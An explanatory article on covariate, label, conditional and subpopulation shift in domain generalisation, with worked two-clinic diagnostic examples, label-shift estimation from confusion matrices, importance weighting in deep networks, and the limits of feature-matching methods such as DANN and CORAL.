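# Covariate shift, label shift and subpopulation shift in the evaluation of domain generalisation

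## What can differ between training and test data

Domain generalisation is the part of machine learning that deals with models that must work on data from sources not used in training. For example, a company might train a tumour detector on tissue slides from four hospitals and sell it to a fifth, or ecologists might train an animal classifier on photographs from some camera traps and use it on photographs from new cameras elsewhere. Researchers call each source a domain. A domain can be one hospital, one camera or one style of drawing, and each has its own typical data. The models are mostly classifiers, which take an input X (a slide, a photograph, facts about a household) and predict a label Y (tumour or no tumour, the species, whether the household receives food stamps).

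Ordinary machine learning assumes that the training examples and the examples a model later has to classify come from the same probability distribution over pairs of inputs X and labels Y. If they do, accuracy on data held back from the training set is a fair forecast of accuracy in use. Distribution shift covers every case in which they don't, which is too broad a range for any single remedy. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a hypothetical worst case in which the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. Someone who had only the new pictures, without labels, could not tell that anything had changed. Every method for coping with shift therefore has to assume that some part of the distribution stays the same, and the named kinds of shift differ mainly in which part that is.

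### The two factorisations

The joint distribution of inputs and labels splits into a product in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$$

The joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(X, Y), can always be written as either P(X)P(Y|X) or P(Y)P(X|Y). In the first product, P(X) is how often each kind of input occurs, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the input, which a classifier tries to estimate. In the second, P(Y) is how common each class is, and P(X|Y) describes what members of a class look like. In each basic shift, one factor of a product changes between training and test data while the other stays the same.

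Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable.) Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and tested on cartoons of them. The inputs look very different, but the correct label for a cat is the same in both.

Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. Two hospitals may have very different rates of a disease although the disease produces the same symptoms in both. Suppose a symptom appears in 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy ones. In a clinic where half the patients are ill, a patient with the symptom has a 90% chance of being ill. In a clinic where one patient in ten is ill, the chance is 50%. So label shift normally changes P(Y|X) as well, and Bayes' rule says by how much:

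$$P(Y\mid X) = \frac{P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y)}{P(X)}$$

Under label shift, P(Y|X) usually changes, and the best decision rule changes with it. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with a single numerical input, where the two classes form bell curves centred on −1.5 and 1.5. When the classes are equally common, the best threshold between them is 0. If the upper class grows to 80% of cases and each curve has a variance of 0.5, the best threshold falls to about −0.23, and a model that still uses 0 makes avoidable errors. If the input fully determines the label, however, P(Y|X) stays the same, and a change in class proportions can satisfy the definitions of both covariate shift and label shift.

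Conditional shift is a change in P(Y|X), the relation between input and label. For example, American states apply different eligibility rules for food stamps, so a household with a given income and number of children may qualify in one state but not in another. Sometimes the definition of the label changes. When doctors moved from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 criteria, they began defining sepsis by organ failure instead of signs of inflammation, so the same patient record could get a different label. The definition of conditional shift also covers most label shift, since P(Y|X) usually changes there too, but the term is useful for changes that class rates alone do not explain.

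P(X|Y) can also change while P(Y) stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of new imaging equipment that makes the same disease look different.

More than one factor can change between training and test data. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues mentioned such mixed shifts only for completeness, because they considered them rarer than other shifts and impossible to solve at the time. The first reason now looks wrong, at least in medicine, where Butler and colleagues regard joint shifts as more common than not. The second now looks too strong. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, analyses a family of mixed shifts in which the ratio of test to training probability is a function of the input times a function of the label. Any shift in this family amounts to a label shift followed by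 a covariate shift, which gives methods considerable structure to exploit, though Tasche also notes that unlabelled test data are not enough to identify the shift without further constraints.

### A change in the mix of groups

Subpopulation shift starts from another picture of the data, as a mixture of groups, each with its own distribution $P_g$. The training and test data contain the same groups in different proportions:

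$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g \qquad\qquad P_{\text{test}} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g$$

In subpopulation shift, the proportions of the groups differ between training and test data, but the distribution within each group stays the same. This change in proportions can produce any of the other three types of shift.

Take a medical test that is much less reliable in children than in adults. Of the children who test positive, 20% are ill; of the adults who test positive, 80% are. One person in ten tests positive in either group. A model trains on records from a clinic where 80% of patients are children, and then goes to a clinic where 80% are adults. Out of 1,000 patients:

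| Clinic | Positive children | Ill among them | Positive adults | Ill among them | Ill among all positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% children, 20% adults | 80 | 16 | 20 | 16 | 32% |
| 20% children, 80% adults | 20 | 4 | 80 | 64 | 68% |

The probability of illness after a positive test has more than doubled, from 32% to 68%, although the probabilities within each age group are unchanged. The type of shift depends on whether the clinics record age. If they do not, X is just the test result. P(X) is then identical in the two clinics and P(Y|X) differs, so this is conditional shift, and it cannot be detected from the inputs alone. If they do record age, X is the pair of test result and age. P(Y|X) is then 20% for a positive child and 80% for a positive adult in both clinics, and only P(X) differs, so the same change is covariate shift.

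Label shift, which requires P(X|Y) to stay the same, fits neither version. If everyone who tests negative is healthy, illness rises from 3.2% to 6.8% of patients, but the share of healthy people who test positive falls from 7.0% to 3.4%, so P(X|Y) changes.

Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, treat the general case, with a group variable U that nobody records. Their starting point is the arithmetic of the table:

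$$P_{\text{test}}(Y\mid X) = \sum_u P(Y\mid X,u)\,P_{\text{test}}(u\mid X)$$

The first factor under the sum is the same in training and test data. The second is the share of group u among people with input X, which changes with the mix of groups. If the hidden group affects everything the clinic observes, corrections that assume covariate shift or label shift both leave an error that more data cannot remove. A column missing from a table can therefore be enough to produce conditional shift. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) studies this problem in data on income and health insurance, and tries to compensate for missing variables with outside information about each place.

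*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the kind of shift also depends on how the groups are defined. If the groups are the classes, their weights are the class rates, and subpopulation shift is label shift. If the groups are demographic, the problem is fairness between them. Much of the research defines each group by a combination of an attribute and the label. In Waterbirds, an image dataset that researchers made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds, most of the training waterbirds appear over water and most of the landbirds over land. The background therefore predicts the label well in the training data but poorly in the test data. This is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but weakens or reverses in the test data.

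Waterbirds also shows that P(Y|X) can stay the same between training and test data while a model's shortcut fails. Every picture contains the bird, so the correct label given the whole picture need not change, but the probability of the label given the background does. A model that classifies by background in effect discards the part of X that would have made the shift harmless, much as a clinic does when it leaves out age.

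### Causes and effects

Both factorisations are always true, so one cannot tell from the formulas which factor to expect to stay the same. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, proposed using causal direction to decide. Their central assumption is that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect carries no information about how often each cause occurs. A change in the frequency of the causes therefore gives no reason to expect the mechanism to change too.

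In causal prediction, the inputs cause the labels, and P(Y|X) is the mechanism. This makes covariate shift plausible, because the mechanism can stay the same when the distribution of inputs changes. One example is gene splicing, in which a cell cuts and rejoins the transcript of a gene. We can assume that the basic splicing machinery is stable across species even though their genomes have different statistics, so a model that predicts splicing from the genetic sequence of one species may work on another.

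Often the label causes the input. When a person writes a 7, the intended digit determines the hand movement that produces the image, and a classifier has to recover that digit from the image. The causal mechanism is then P(X|Y), and predicting the label from the input is anticausal. If people start writing more 7s, the way they write a 7 should stay the same, so label shift is the natural assumption, and P(Y|X) will change with the class rates.

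Moreno-Torres and colleagues sort problems in the same way. They use medical diagnosis as the standard case of labels that cause inputs, since diseases cause symptoms, and credit card fraud as an example of inputs that cause labels, since the card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. The fraud example is debatable, because one could equally say that a thief's possession of the card causes the odd purchases, which would make the label a cause of the inputs. For many real datasets, the direction is a judgement about the subject matter, and some columns in a single table may be causes of the label while others are effects.

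Covariate shift can cause errors even when the causal direction is known. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that the learned rule may need to change even if P(Y|X) does not. A model trained on finite data tends towards a simple function that fits well where the training inputs are dense. For example, a straight line may fit a short stretch of a curve closely but fit poorly further along, even though the curve itself is unchanged.

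The larger limitation is that their argument covers only one cause and one effect, with no hidden third variable influencing both. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, add that variable and let its distribution differ between domains. If it acts on the labels, which cause the inputs, the result is label shift. If it acts on the inputs, which cause the labels, the result is covariate shift. If it acts on both directly, P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) can all change together. In a simulation of this last case, Y rose with X within every domain, but a linear regression on the pooled data had a negative slope, an instance of Simpson's paradox. Three methods designed for unseen domains behaved similarly.

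Inferring the cause of a shift from the statistics alone can lead to the wrong fix. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that does badly at a second hospital, where the inputs have a visibly different distribution. The staff treat this as covariate shift and give more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones, with little effect. The two hospitals use different monitors, which produce different numbers for the same patient, so the staff needed to calibrate the measurements instead.

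### Inputs that could not have occurred in training

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs that it could produce. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) builds on the exact definition, in which a point belongs to the support if every neighbourhood of it has positive probability. Much of the theory of shift implicitly assumes that the training support covers the test support. Reweighting, for example, gives each training example a weight equal to its probability in the test data divided by its probability in the training data, and this ratio is infinite where the training probability is zero. Tasche adopts a version of the assumption for inputs and labels together and remarks that it is rather strong.

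The training and test supports match in the move between clinics, since both clinics treat children and adults. They do not match in the cartoon example, because a collection of photographs contains no cartoons, however large it is. The training distribution does not determine P(Y|X) at inputs it never produces, so any value there is consistent with it. Chen and Xia prove that the usual measure of conditional shift, which averages the difference between the training and test versions of P(Y|X), has no definite value in this case. The claim that P(Y|X) "stays the same" between photographs and cartoons therefore rests on what people know about drawings of cats, and no one can confirm or refute it from the photographs.

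Chen and Xia address this by comparing the labels of nearby inputs. They use optimal transport to match the training inputs to the test inputs with the least total movement, which pairs each test input mostly with training inputs close to it. They then average the difference between the labels within the pairs. This measure is defined even if the supports do not overlap, and it reduces to the older measure when the inputs have not shifted and the labels are deterministic and numerical. The measured amount of conditional shift depends on the choice of distance, since two pictures that are far apart pixel by pixel can be close in the internal representation of a trained network.

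Failures of support can have serious consequences. Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to obtain, so the company used samples from university students as its healthy group. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or other factors unrelated to the disease. But the data included no healthy men of the age at which the disease occurs, and according to the book, conventional methods were unlikely to correct for this.

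### What the developer has, and what counts as success

Domain adaptation and domain generalisation differ in whether the developer has unlabelled data from the test domain. In domain adaptation, the fifth hospital sends its slides without the diagnoses. The developer can compare them with the old slides and, under the right assumption about the shift, correct the model. In domain generalisation, the developer has nothing from the fifth hospital, only several training domains, usually with a record of which domain each example came from, and hopes that whatever is constant across them will also hold in the next one. This setting is harder, and the developer cannot check beforehand which kind of shift will occur.

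The baseline against which researchers compare every special method is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, which is simply standard training. It pools the data from all training domains and picks the model f with the lowest average loss, where the loss ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The formula weights every example equally, regardless of domain or group, so a group counts in proportion to its size. In the Waterbirds training set, 3,498 of the 4,795 images belong to the largest combination of bird and background, and 56 belong to the smallest. A model that misclassified only those 56 images would still have a training accuracy of 98.8%.

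Worst-group accuracy exposes such a model, because it is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, in this case zero. It is more than a gesture towards fairness. Suppose that a developer knows the groups but not the proportions in which they will turn up. The loss on any mixture is a weighted average of the losses on the groups, and an average cannot exceed its largest member, so the worst possible mixture consists entirely of the worst group. Preparing for every mix is thus the same problem as improving the worst group:

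$$\min_f \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, is the usual target under subpopulation shift. For unseen domains, researchers more often report average accuracy over the test data. They compare in-distribution accuracy, measured on held-out data from the training domains, with out-of-distribution accuracy, measured on data from the shifted test distribution. The gap between the two is only a rough measure of how much the shift reduces accuracy, since the new domain may be inherently harder.

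### One name, several shifts

None of these names is standard across papers. Label shift is also called prior probability shift or target shift, and conditional shift is also called concept shift, concept drift or Y|X-shift. The more serious problem is that papers use the same name for different formulas.

The term "label shift" is defined least consistently. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines it as a change in P(Y) with P(Y|X) fixed. If P(Y|X) is fixed, P(Y) can change only if the distribution of inputs changes, so this is covariate shift. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, defines it as a change in P(Y) while the distribution of inputs stays the same. That is conditional shift, because P(Y|X) has to change, and the clinics with unrecorded ages would be an example. Counting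 the standard definition, "label shift" has been used for all three basic shifts.

"Conditional shift" can mean a change in either of two conditional distributions. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses it for a change in P(Y|X), while *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) uses it for a change in P(X|Y) with the class rates fixed, as with the new imaging equipment.

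Covariate shift has been defined inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected definitions from earlier papers and found one under which covariate shift occurs when P(Y|X) changes, the reverse of the usual meaning. They proposed reserving the term for problems in which inputs cause labels, a restriction that many later authors ignore. This restriction could exclude the textbook's example of covariate shift, the move from photographs to cartoons. If being a cat causes a picture to look like a cat, the move changes P(X|Y) while the class rates stay the same, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues would have to classify it as concept shift.

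Definitions of subpopulation shift differ on whether every test group must occur in training. In *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, every test group does, and only the proportions change. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) uses the same term for groups that are entirely absent from training. For example, a model learns "dog" from poodles and terriers and is tested on Dalmatians. In this setting, models trained in the standard way lost more than 30% in accuracy in most cases, while human annotators lost very little. Yang and colleagues count both cases as subpopulation shift but call the one with absent groups attribute generalisation. Giving rare groups more weight in training can help in the *WILDS* setting, but this cannot be done for groups with no training examples.

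## A diagnostic model moved to a clinic with different patients

Suppose two clinics, A and B, give every patient the same test for a disease. The test is positive for 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people. A developer uses complete records from clinic A, where 10% of patients are ill, to build a model that takes only the test result as input and outputs "ill" or "healthy". Clinic B, which has different patients, then starts using the model.

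Out of 1,000 patients at clinic A, 100 are ill and 900 are healthy. The test is positive for 80 of the ill and 90 of the healthy, so 17% of patients test positive, and 47% of those (80 of 170) are ill. Since even a patient who tests positive is slightly more likely to be healthy than ill, the rule with the fewest mistakes at clinic A is to classify everyone as healthy. That rule is wrong for 10% of patients, while following the test would be wrong for 11% (20 missed cases and 90 false alarms).

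At clinic B, 38% of patients test positive. Doctors there have not yet diagnosed them, so the developer has only unlabelled data, as in domain adaptation. Whether the model should still predict "healthy" depends on why the rate of positive tests rose.

Suppose first that it rose through label shift. Clinic B has more ill patients, but the test still catches 80% of them and still flags 10% of the healthy. If p is the share of ill patients at B, then

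$$0.8\,p + 0.1\,(1-p) = 0.38$$

and p is 0.4. Out of 1,000 patients, 320 of the 400 ill people and 60 of the 600 healthy people test positive, so 84% of positive patients are ill. The old model is now wrong for 40% of patients, and following the test is wrong for only 14%.

Covariate shift could also produce a positive rate of 38%. In that case a patient with a given test result is exactly as likely to be ill at B as at A, and B simply has more patients with positive results. This would make sense if the test detected a cause of the disease, such as a toxin in the blood, and more people near clinic B had the toxin in theirs. As at clinic A, 47.1% of positive patients and 2.4% of negative patients are ill, so the share of ill patients at B is

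$$0.38 \times 0.471 + 0.62 \times 0.024 = 0.194$$

Always answering "healthy" is then wrong for 19.4% of patients. A developer who assumed label shift and switched to following the test would raise the error to 21.6%.

| Clinic | Ill | Ill among positives | Error if always "healthy" | Error if following the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 47% | 10% | 11% |
| B under label shift | 40% | 84% | 40% | 14% |
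| B under covariate shift | 19.4% | 47% | 19.4% | 21.6% |

The two cases produce identical unlabelled data at clinic B but require opposite decisions. Test results from more patients at B would only make the 38% figure more precise. To choose, the developer has to know something about the disease and the test, or get diagnoses for some of B's patients.

The size of the conflict depends on the weight given to each kind of mistake. In the table, a missed illness and a false alarm count as equally bad. If a missed illness were twice as bad, the best choice would be to answer "ill" whenever the probability of illness exceeded one third, and following the test would be best in all three rows.

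In domain generalisation the developer must choose a rule before seeing any patients from clinic B, and so does not know even the 38%. Under label shift, following the test is wrong for 20% of ill people and 10% of healthy people, so its error cannot exceed 20%, whatever the share of ill patients. The error of always answering "healthy" equals that share, so it can be as high as 100%. Under covariate shift, the error of following the test can also exceed 20%. If every patient at B tested positive, it would be wrong for 53% of them. Choosing a rule therefore means assuming a kind of shift, and the developer cannot tell from clinic A's data alone which assumption is right.

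### Estimating class rates without labels

The equation for p generalises to any number of classes and any classifier. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, start from a case much like the two clinics. A model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients in January. They ask what the real rate is and suspect that it is even higher, because a model trained when the disease was rare will tend to predict "healthy" in uncertain cases.

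Their method uses the model's confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true class. A model's answer ŷ depends on the true class only through the input. If P(X|Y) is the same in training and test data, the model must therefore make each kind of mistake at the same rate in both. This gives one equation for each possible answer i:

$$P_{\text{test}}(\hat y = i) = \sum_j P_{\text{train}}(\hat y = i,\, y = j)\; w_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{P_{\text{test}}(y=j)}{P_{\text{train}}(y=j)}$$

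The developer can measure the left side on unlabelled test data and the confusion matrix on labelled training data that the model did not learn from. The unknowns are the weights w, which state how much more common each class has become. For the two clinics, with the test result as the answer, the equations are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.08 & 0.09 \\ 0.02 & 0.81 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w_{\text{ill}} \\ w_{\text{healthy}} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.38 \\ 0.62 \end{pmatrix}$$

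The solution is 4 for the ill and 2/3 for the healthy. Multiplying these values by clinic A's rates of 10% and 90% gives 40% and 60%, as before.

The equations have a single solution only if the matrix is invertible, meaning that the model's pattern of answers for one class is not a linear combination of its patterns for the others. Even a model that makes many mistakes can meet this condition. The best rule at clinic A fails it because the rule answers "healthy" for everyone at both clinics, so we can't infer anything about B's patients from its answers. Lipton and colleagues recommend using the model's probabilities instead in such cases. A model that outputs 47.1% for patients who test positive and 2.4% for those who test negative has an average output of 38.1% for ill patients and 6.9% for healthy ones at clinic A. Its average output at clinic B is 19.4%. Solving the equations with these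 averages again gives p = 0.4.

The average output, 19.4%, equals the rate of illness at B under covariate shift, but is less than half that rate under label shift.

Even when the matrix is invertible, the estimates can be too noisy to be useful. In the clinic example the solution is p = (0.38 − 0.1)/0.7, so the method divides any sampling error in the positive rate by 0.7. With 1,000 patients at B, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points for the positive rate and 2.2 for the rate of illness. If the test were positive for 55% of ill people and 45% of healthy people, the divisor would be 0.1 and the standard error of the rate of illness about 16 points. Lipton and colleagues prove more generally that the bound on the squared error of the estimated weights grows as the smallest singular value of the matrix shrinks. Estimated weights for rare classes can even be negative, and they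 set these to zero because a negative weight would lower the loss when the model makes mistakes.

The same idea can also detect label shift because, under the method's assumptions, the class rates have changed if and only if the distribution of the model's answers has changed. Comparing answers is much easier than comparing images, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. When Lipton and colleagues removed half of the fives from a training set of handwritten digits, their test detected the shift more reliably than a leading method that compared the images directly. After submitting their paper, they learned that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966 to relate a cheap screening test to a more reliable one.

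Richer inputs also allow a partial check of the label shift assumption. Under label shift, the patients at B must look like some mixture of A's ill and healthy patients. If the only input is a positive or negative result, every positive rate between 10% and 80% fits some mixture, so no rate in that range can reveal a violation. If the input is an X-ray, most changes in the images would fit no mixture. Lipton and colleagues therefore suggest reweighting the training inputs by the estimated class weights and testing whether they resemble the test inputs. A clear mismatch would rule out label shift. Covariate shift has no comparable check because it permits any change in P(X) among inputs that the training data cover.

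### Importance weighting

Once a developer has estimated how the distribution changed, the classical correction is importance weighting, the reweighting of training examples by the ratio of test to training probability. For covariate shift, the standard reference is Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. The weight of an example depends only on its input:

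$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big), \qquad w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{test}}(x)}{P_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

A positive patient from A gets a weight of 0.38/0.17, or 2.24, and a negative patient gets 0.62/0.83, or 0.75. These weights don't change the model's predictions. All 170 positive patients have the same weight, so 47% of them are still ill after weighting, and the best prediction for them is still "healthy". If B differs by covariate shift, that prediction was already the best one. If B differs by label shift, the error stays at 40%, because weights that depend only on the input cannot change P(Y|X).

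Weighting by input matters when the model is too simple to represent the true relation everywhere, like a straight line fitted to a curve. The weights then move its mistakes to inputs that are rare in the test data. A model flexible enough to fit the whole curve learns the same function with or without weights, given enough data.

Weights that depend on the label change P(Y|X). If each ill patient from A has a weight of 4 and each healthy patient a weight of 2/3, the patients who test positive amount to 320 ill and 60 healthy, and a model trained on the weighted data learns to follow the test. Lipton and colleagues use this correction after estimating the class rates.

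Importance weighting often has little lasting effect in deep networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to distinguish photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, with 5,000 of each. They varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256 and trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but by the end there was no clear relation. Networks with different weights agreed on an average of 82% of test images, after a majority vote over nine runs for each weight. Single runs with the same weight but different random starting points agreed on 78%, so changing the weights affected the labels no more than changing the starting point did.

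The likely reason is that a large network can classify every training example correctly, so it doesn't have to misclassify some examples to get others right. Theory for linear models supports this. If a line can separate the classes, long training moves the model's boundary towards the line with the widest margin, whose position depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) adds that, in this setting, the weights do affect how fast training converges.

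Byrd and Lipton also gave 5% of the training images the wrong label, so that the two classes overlapped. The weights still had little effect, because the network could memorise the wrong labels too. The clinic model is different, because 80 ill patients and 90 healthy ones have the same input. No model can be right about all of them, and the weights determine which ones it gets wrong. Chest X-rays are all different, so a large network could fit each one separately.

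Weighting the examples still had an effect after long training when the network was trained with L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters. But the size of the correction depended partly on the strength of the penalty, which is unrelated to how many people are ill at clinic B. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, also preserved some effect, for reasons Byrd and Lipton could not establish. Dropout, another common form of regularisation, did not preserve it. Removing examples of one class from the training data did change the network's answers, so Byrd and Lipton suggest discarding data as an alternative to weighting when the dataset is large enough.

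These results qualify the earlier success with label shift in work that Lipton co-wrote. Those experiments on photographs stopped after 10 epochs, while the weights still had an effect. Byrd and Lipton found that some networks needed up to 200 epochs before their test accuracy settled. They saw the same pattern in BERT, a language model. Developers usually train BERT for three or four epochs on a new task, but the effect of extreme weights took over 100 epochs to disappear. A developer who stops early may therefore get a useful correction, though its size will depend on when training stops. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated part of the study and also found that the effect faded.

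A safer option is to adjust the trained network's outputs without retraining it. The developer multiplies the probability of each class by that class's weight and rescales the results to sum to one. For a patient who tests positive, multiplying 47.1% for "ill" by 4 and 52.9% for "healthy" by 2/3, then rescaling, gives an 84% probability of illness, which is correct under label shift. This method requires the original probabilities to be accurate, and a network that has fitted its training data perfectly may be far too confident.

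### Matching the features

Many methods for new domains instead train a network so that its internal features, the numbers it computes from an input before choosing a label, have the same distribution in every domain. The hope is that a classifier trained on these features will work wherever they have that same distribution.

The best-known version is DANN, from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015). It has a feature extractor, a label classifier and a domain classifier, which predicts from the features which domain an input came from. A gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the domain classifier passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 during backpropagation. Each update therefore trains the domain classifier to distinguish the domains and the extractor to make them harder to distinguish. The extractor also receives the label classifier's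 gradient, which is not reversed, so training favours features that predict the label but not the domain.

CORAL, a simpler method, penalises differences between the domains' feature covariances, which measure how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. *Deep CORAL* (2016) adds this penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty ignores other differences. For example, a feature that is positive for 17% of patients at one clinic and 83% at another has the same variance at both, so CORAL would not penalise this difference. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that the method captures only these second-order statistics, but reports that it works fairly well in practice.

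Both methods began in domain adaptation, where they match the training data to unlabelled test data. In domain generalisation, developers use them to match several training domains to one another, hoping that the next domain will match too.

Matching the feature distributions of two clinics forces errors when their class rates differ. Suppose clinic B differs from clinic A by label shift, with 10% of patients ill at A and 40% at B, and the features have exactly the same distribution at both. Any classifier that uses only these features will then label the same fraction r of patients as ill at each clinic. If r is 10%, at least 30% of the patients at B are ill but missed, and if r is 40%, at least 30% of the patients at A get a false alarm. In general, the error rate is at least |r − 0.1| at A and at least |r − 0.4| at B, so the two error rates sum to at least 30 percentage points.

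Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that if a classifier makes positive predictions at the same rate in two groups, its error rates on them sum to at least the difference between the groups' base rates. Their paper is about fairness between demographic groups, where this equal rate is a requirement called demographic parity, but the same arithmetic applies here. The error rate for at least one group must therefore be at least half the difference, which is 15 points in this case.

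Following the test result gives an error of 11% at A and 14% at B, a total of 25 points. So a model whose features match perfectly across the two clinics must have a higher total error than the test alone, however rich its inputs. If the test result is the only input, the total is higher still. The rate of positive results differs between the clinics, so the features can match only if the model ignores the result. The best it can then do is always answer "healthy", which gives a total error of 50 points.

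In practice the features match only approximately. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a bound for that case. Let ε be the error in each domain, and let d be the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of the difference between two distributions that runs from 0 to 1. If the labels differ between domains at least as much as the features Z do, then

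$$\varepsilon_{\text{train}} + \varepsilon_{\text{test}} \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big( d(Y_{\text{train}}, Y_{\text{test}}) - d(Z_{\text{train}}, Z_{\text{test}}) \Big)^2$$

For illness rates of 10% and 40%, the distance between the label distributions is about 0.30. With perfectly matched features the bound is 4.6 points, much weaker than the 30 points from the direct argument, but the bound also applies when features are only partly matched. If the feature is the unmodified test result, the bound is about half a point, and it rises as training makes the features more alike.

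Matching the feature distributions of two domains can fail even when their class rates are equal. Zhao and colleagues construct an example with one numerical input. The training inputs lie between −1 and 0, and those above −1/2 belong to class 1. The test inputs lie between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 belong to class 1. The rule "class 1 if the input is between −1/2 and 3/2" classifies every input correctly in both domains. A feature extractor can match the domains perfectly by adding 1 to each training input and subtracting 1 from each test input, so that both fill the interval from 0 to 1. But class 1 then occupies the upper half of that interval in the training data and the lower half in the test data. For any rule based on the matched feature, the error rates on the two domains add up to 100%, so a model that is perfect on the training domain is always wrong on the test domain.

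Half of each domain belongs to class 1 in this example, so the lower bound is zero and gives the developer no warning. The original problem can count as covariate shift because one labelling rule holds for all inputs, although the two domains share no inputs. Matching turned it into conditional shift. Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the test error, which has three parts: the training error, the distance between the feature distributions, and the average difference between the two domains in the correct label for a given feature. DANN reduces the first two but does not limit the third, which the developer cannot measure without labels from the test domain.

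They then trained DANN to transfer between three collections of digit images with different class rates. In all four transfers, test accuracy rose quickly for fewer than 10 iterations and then slowly declined, while training accuracy continued to rise. The theory would predict this pattern, but the evidence is only suggestive because the collections also differ in appearance. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the class rates from that of a bad match like the one in the numerical example.

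One response is to match the features within each class instead of overall. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) assumes that the features of each class have the same distribution in both domains, while the class rates may differ. Its method weights the training examples using estimated class weights before matching them to the test data. In the clinic example, giving A's ill patients a weight of 4 and its healthy patients a weight of 2/3 raises A's rate of positive tests from 17% to 38%. This equals the other clinic's rate, so matching no longer pushes the model to discard the test result.

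Matching both overall and within each class is impossible without losing everything. Let a be the share of ill patients with some feature value and b the share of healthy patients with it, and suppose that both shares are the same at the two clinics. If the feature is also equally common overall, then

$$0.1\,a + 0.9\,b = 0.4\,a + 0.6\,b$$

which holds only if a equals b. Since this applies to every feature value, the features of ill and healthy patients are indistinguishable. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves the general result for fair representations: when base rates differ, removing group information both overall and within each class removes all predictive signal.

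### Thirteen methods under changing class rates

Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, measured how often such failures happen. Their benchmark covers domain adaptation under what they call relaxed label shift, where the class rates may change by any amount while the appearance of each class changes in a limited and natural way. They argue that even textbook examples of label shift fit this description. During the COVID-19 epidemic, for instance, the share of positive tests changed along with treatment, the ages of infected people and the virus itself.

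The benchmark combines 14 datasets of images, text and tables, including satellite photographs, tissue slides from different hospitals, and records of hospital readmission. These give 56 pairs of training and test domains. Most pairs have nearly the same class rates in both domains, so Garg and colleagues created label shift by resampling the test data. They drew new class rates at random around the original ones, at four levels of severity, and also kept the original rates for comparison. This made 560 pairs, on which they trained more than 30,000 models using 13 adaptation methods.

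When the class rates changed little or not at all, the methods often did better than standard training on the labelled data alone. Under the most severe label shift, nearly all of them did worse. Earlier studies had shown this for DANN and its relatives. Garg and colleagues also found it in self-training, where a model labels the test data and then learns from those labels, and in methods that only recompute a network's internal averages on the test data. Noisy Student, a form of self-training, was the exception. Using the unlabelled data could therefore make a model for clinic B less accurate.

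Their remedy has two steps and works with almost any of the methods:

1. Before each pass through the data, sample the training data so that every class is equally common. Do the same for the test data, using the model's current guesses in place of labels.
2. After training, estimate the class rates in the test domain with a method such as the confusion matrix, and multiply the model's outputs by them.

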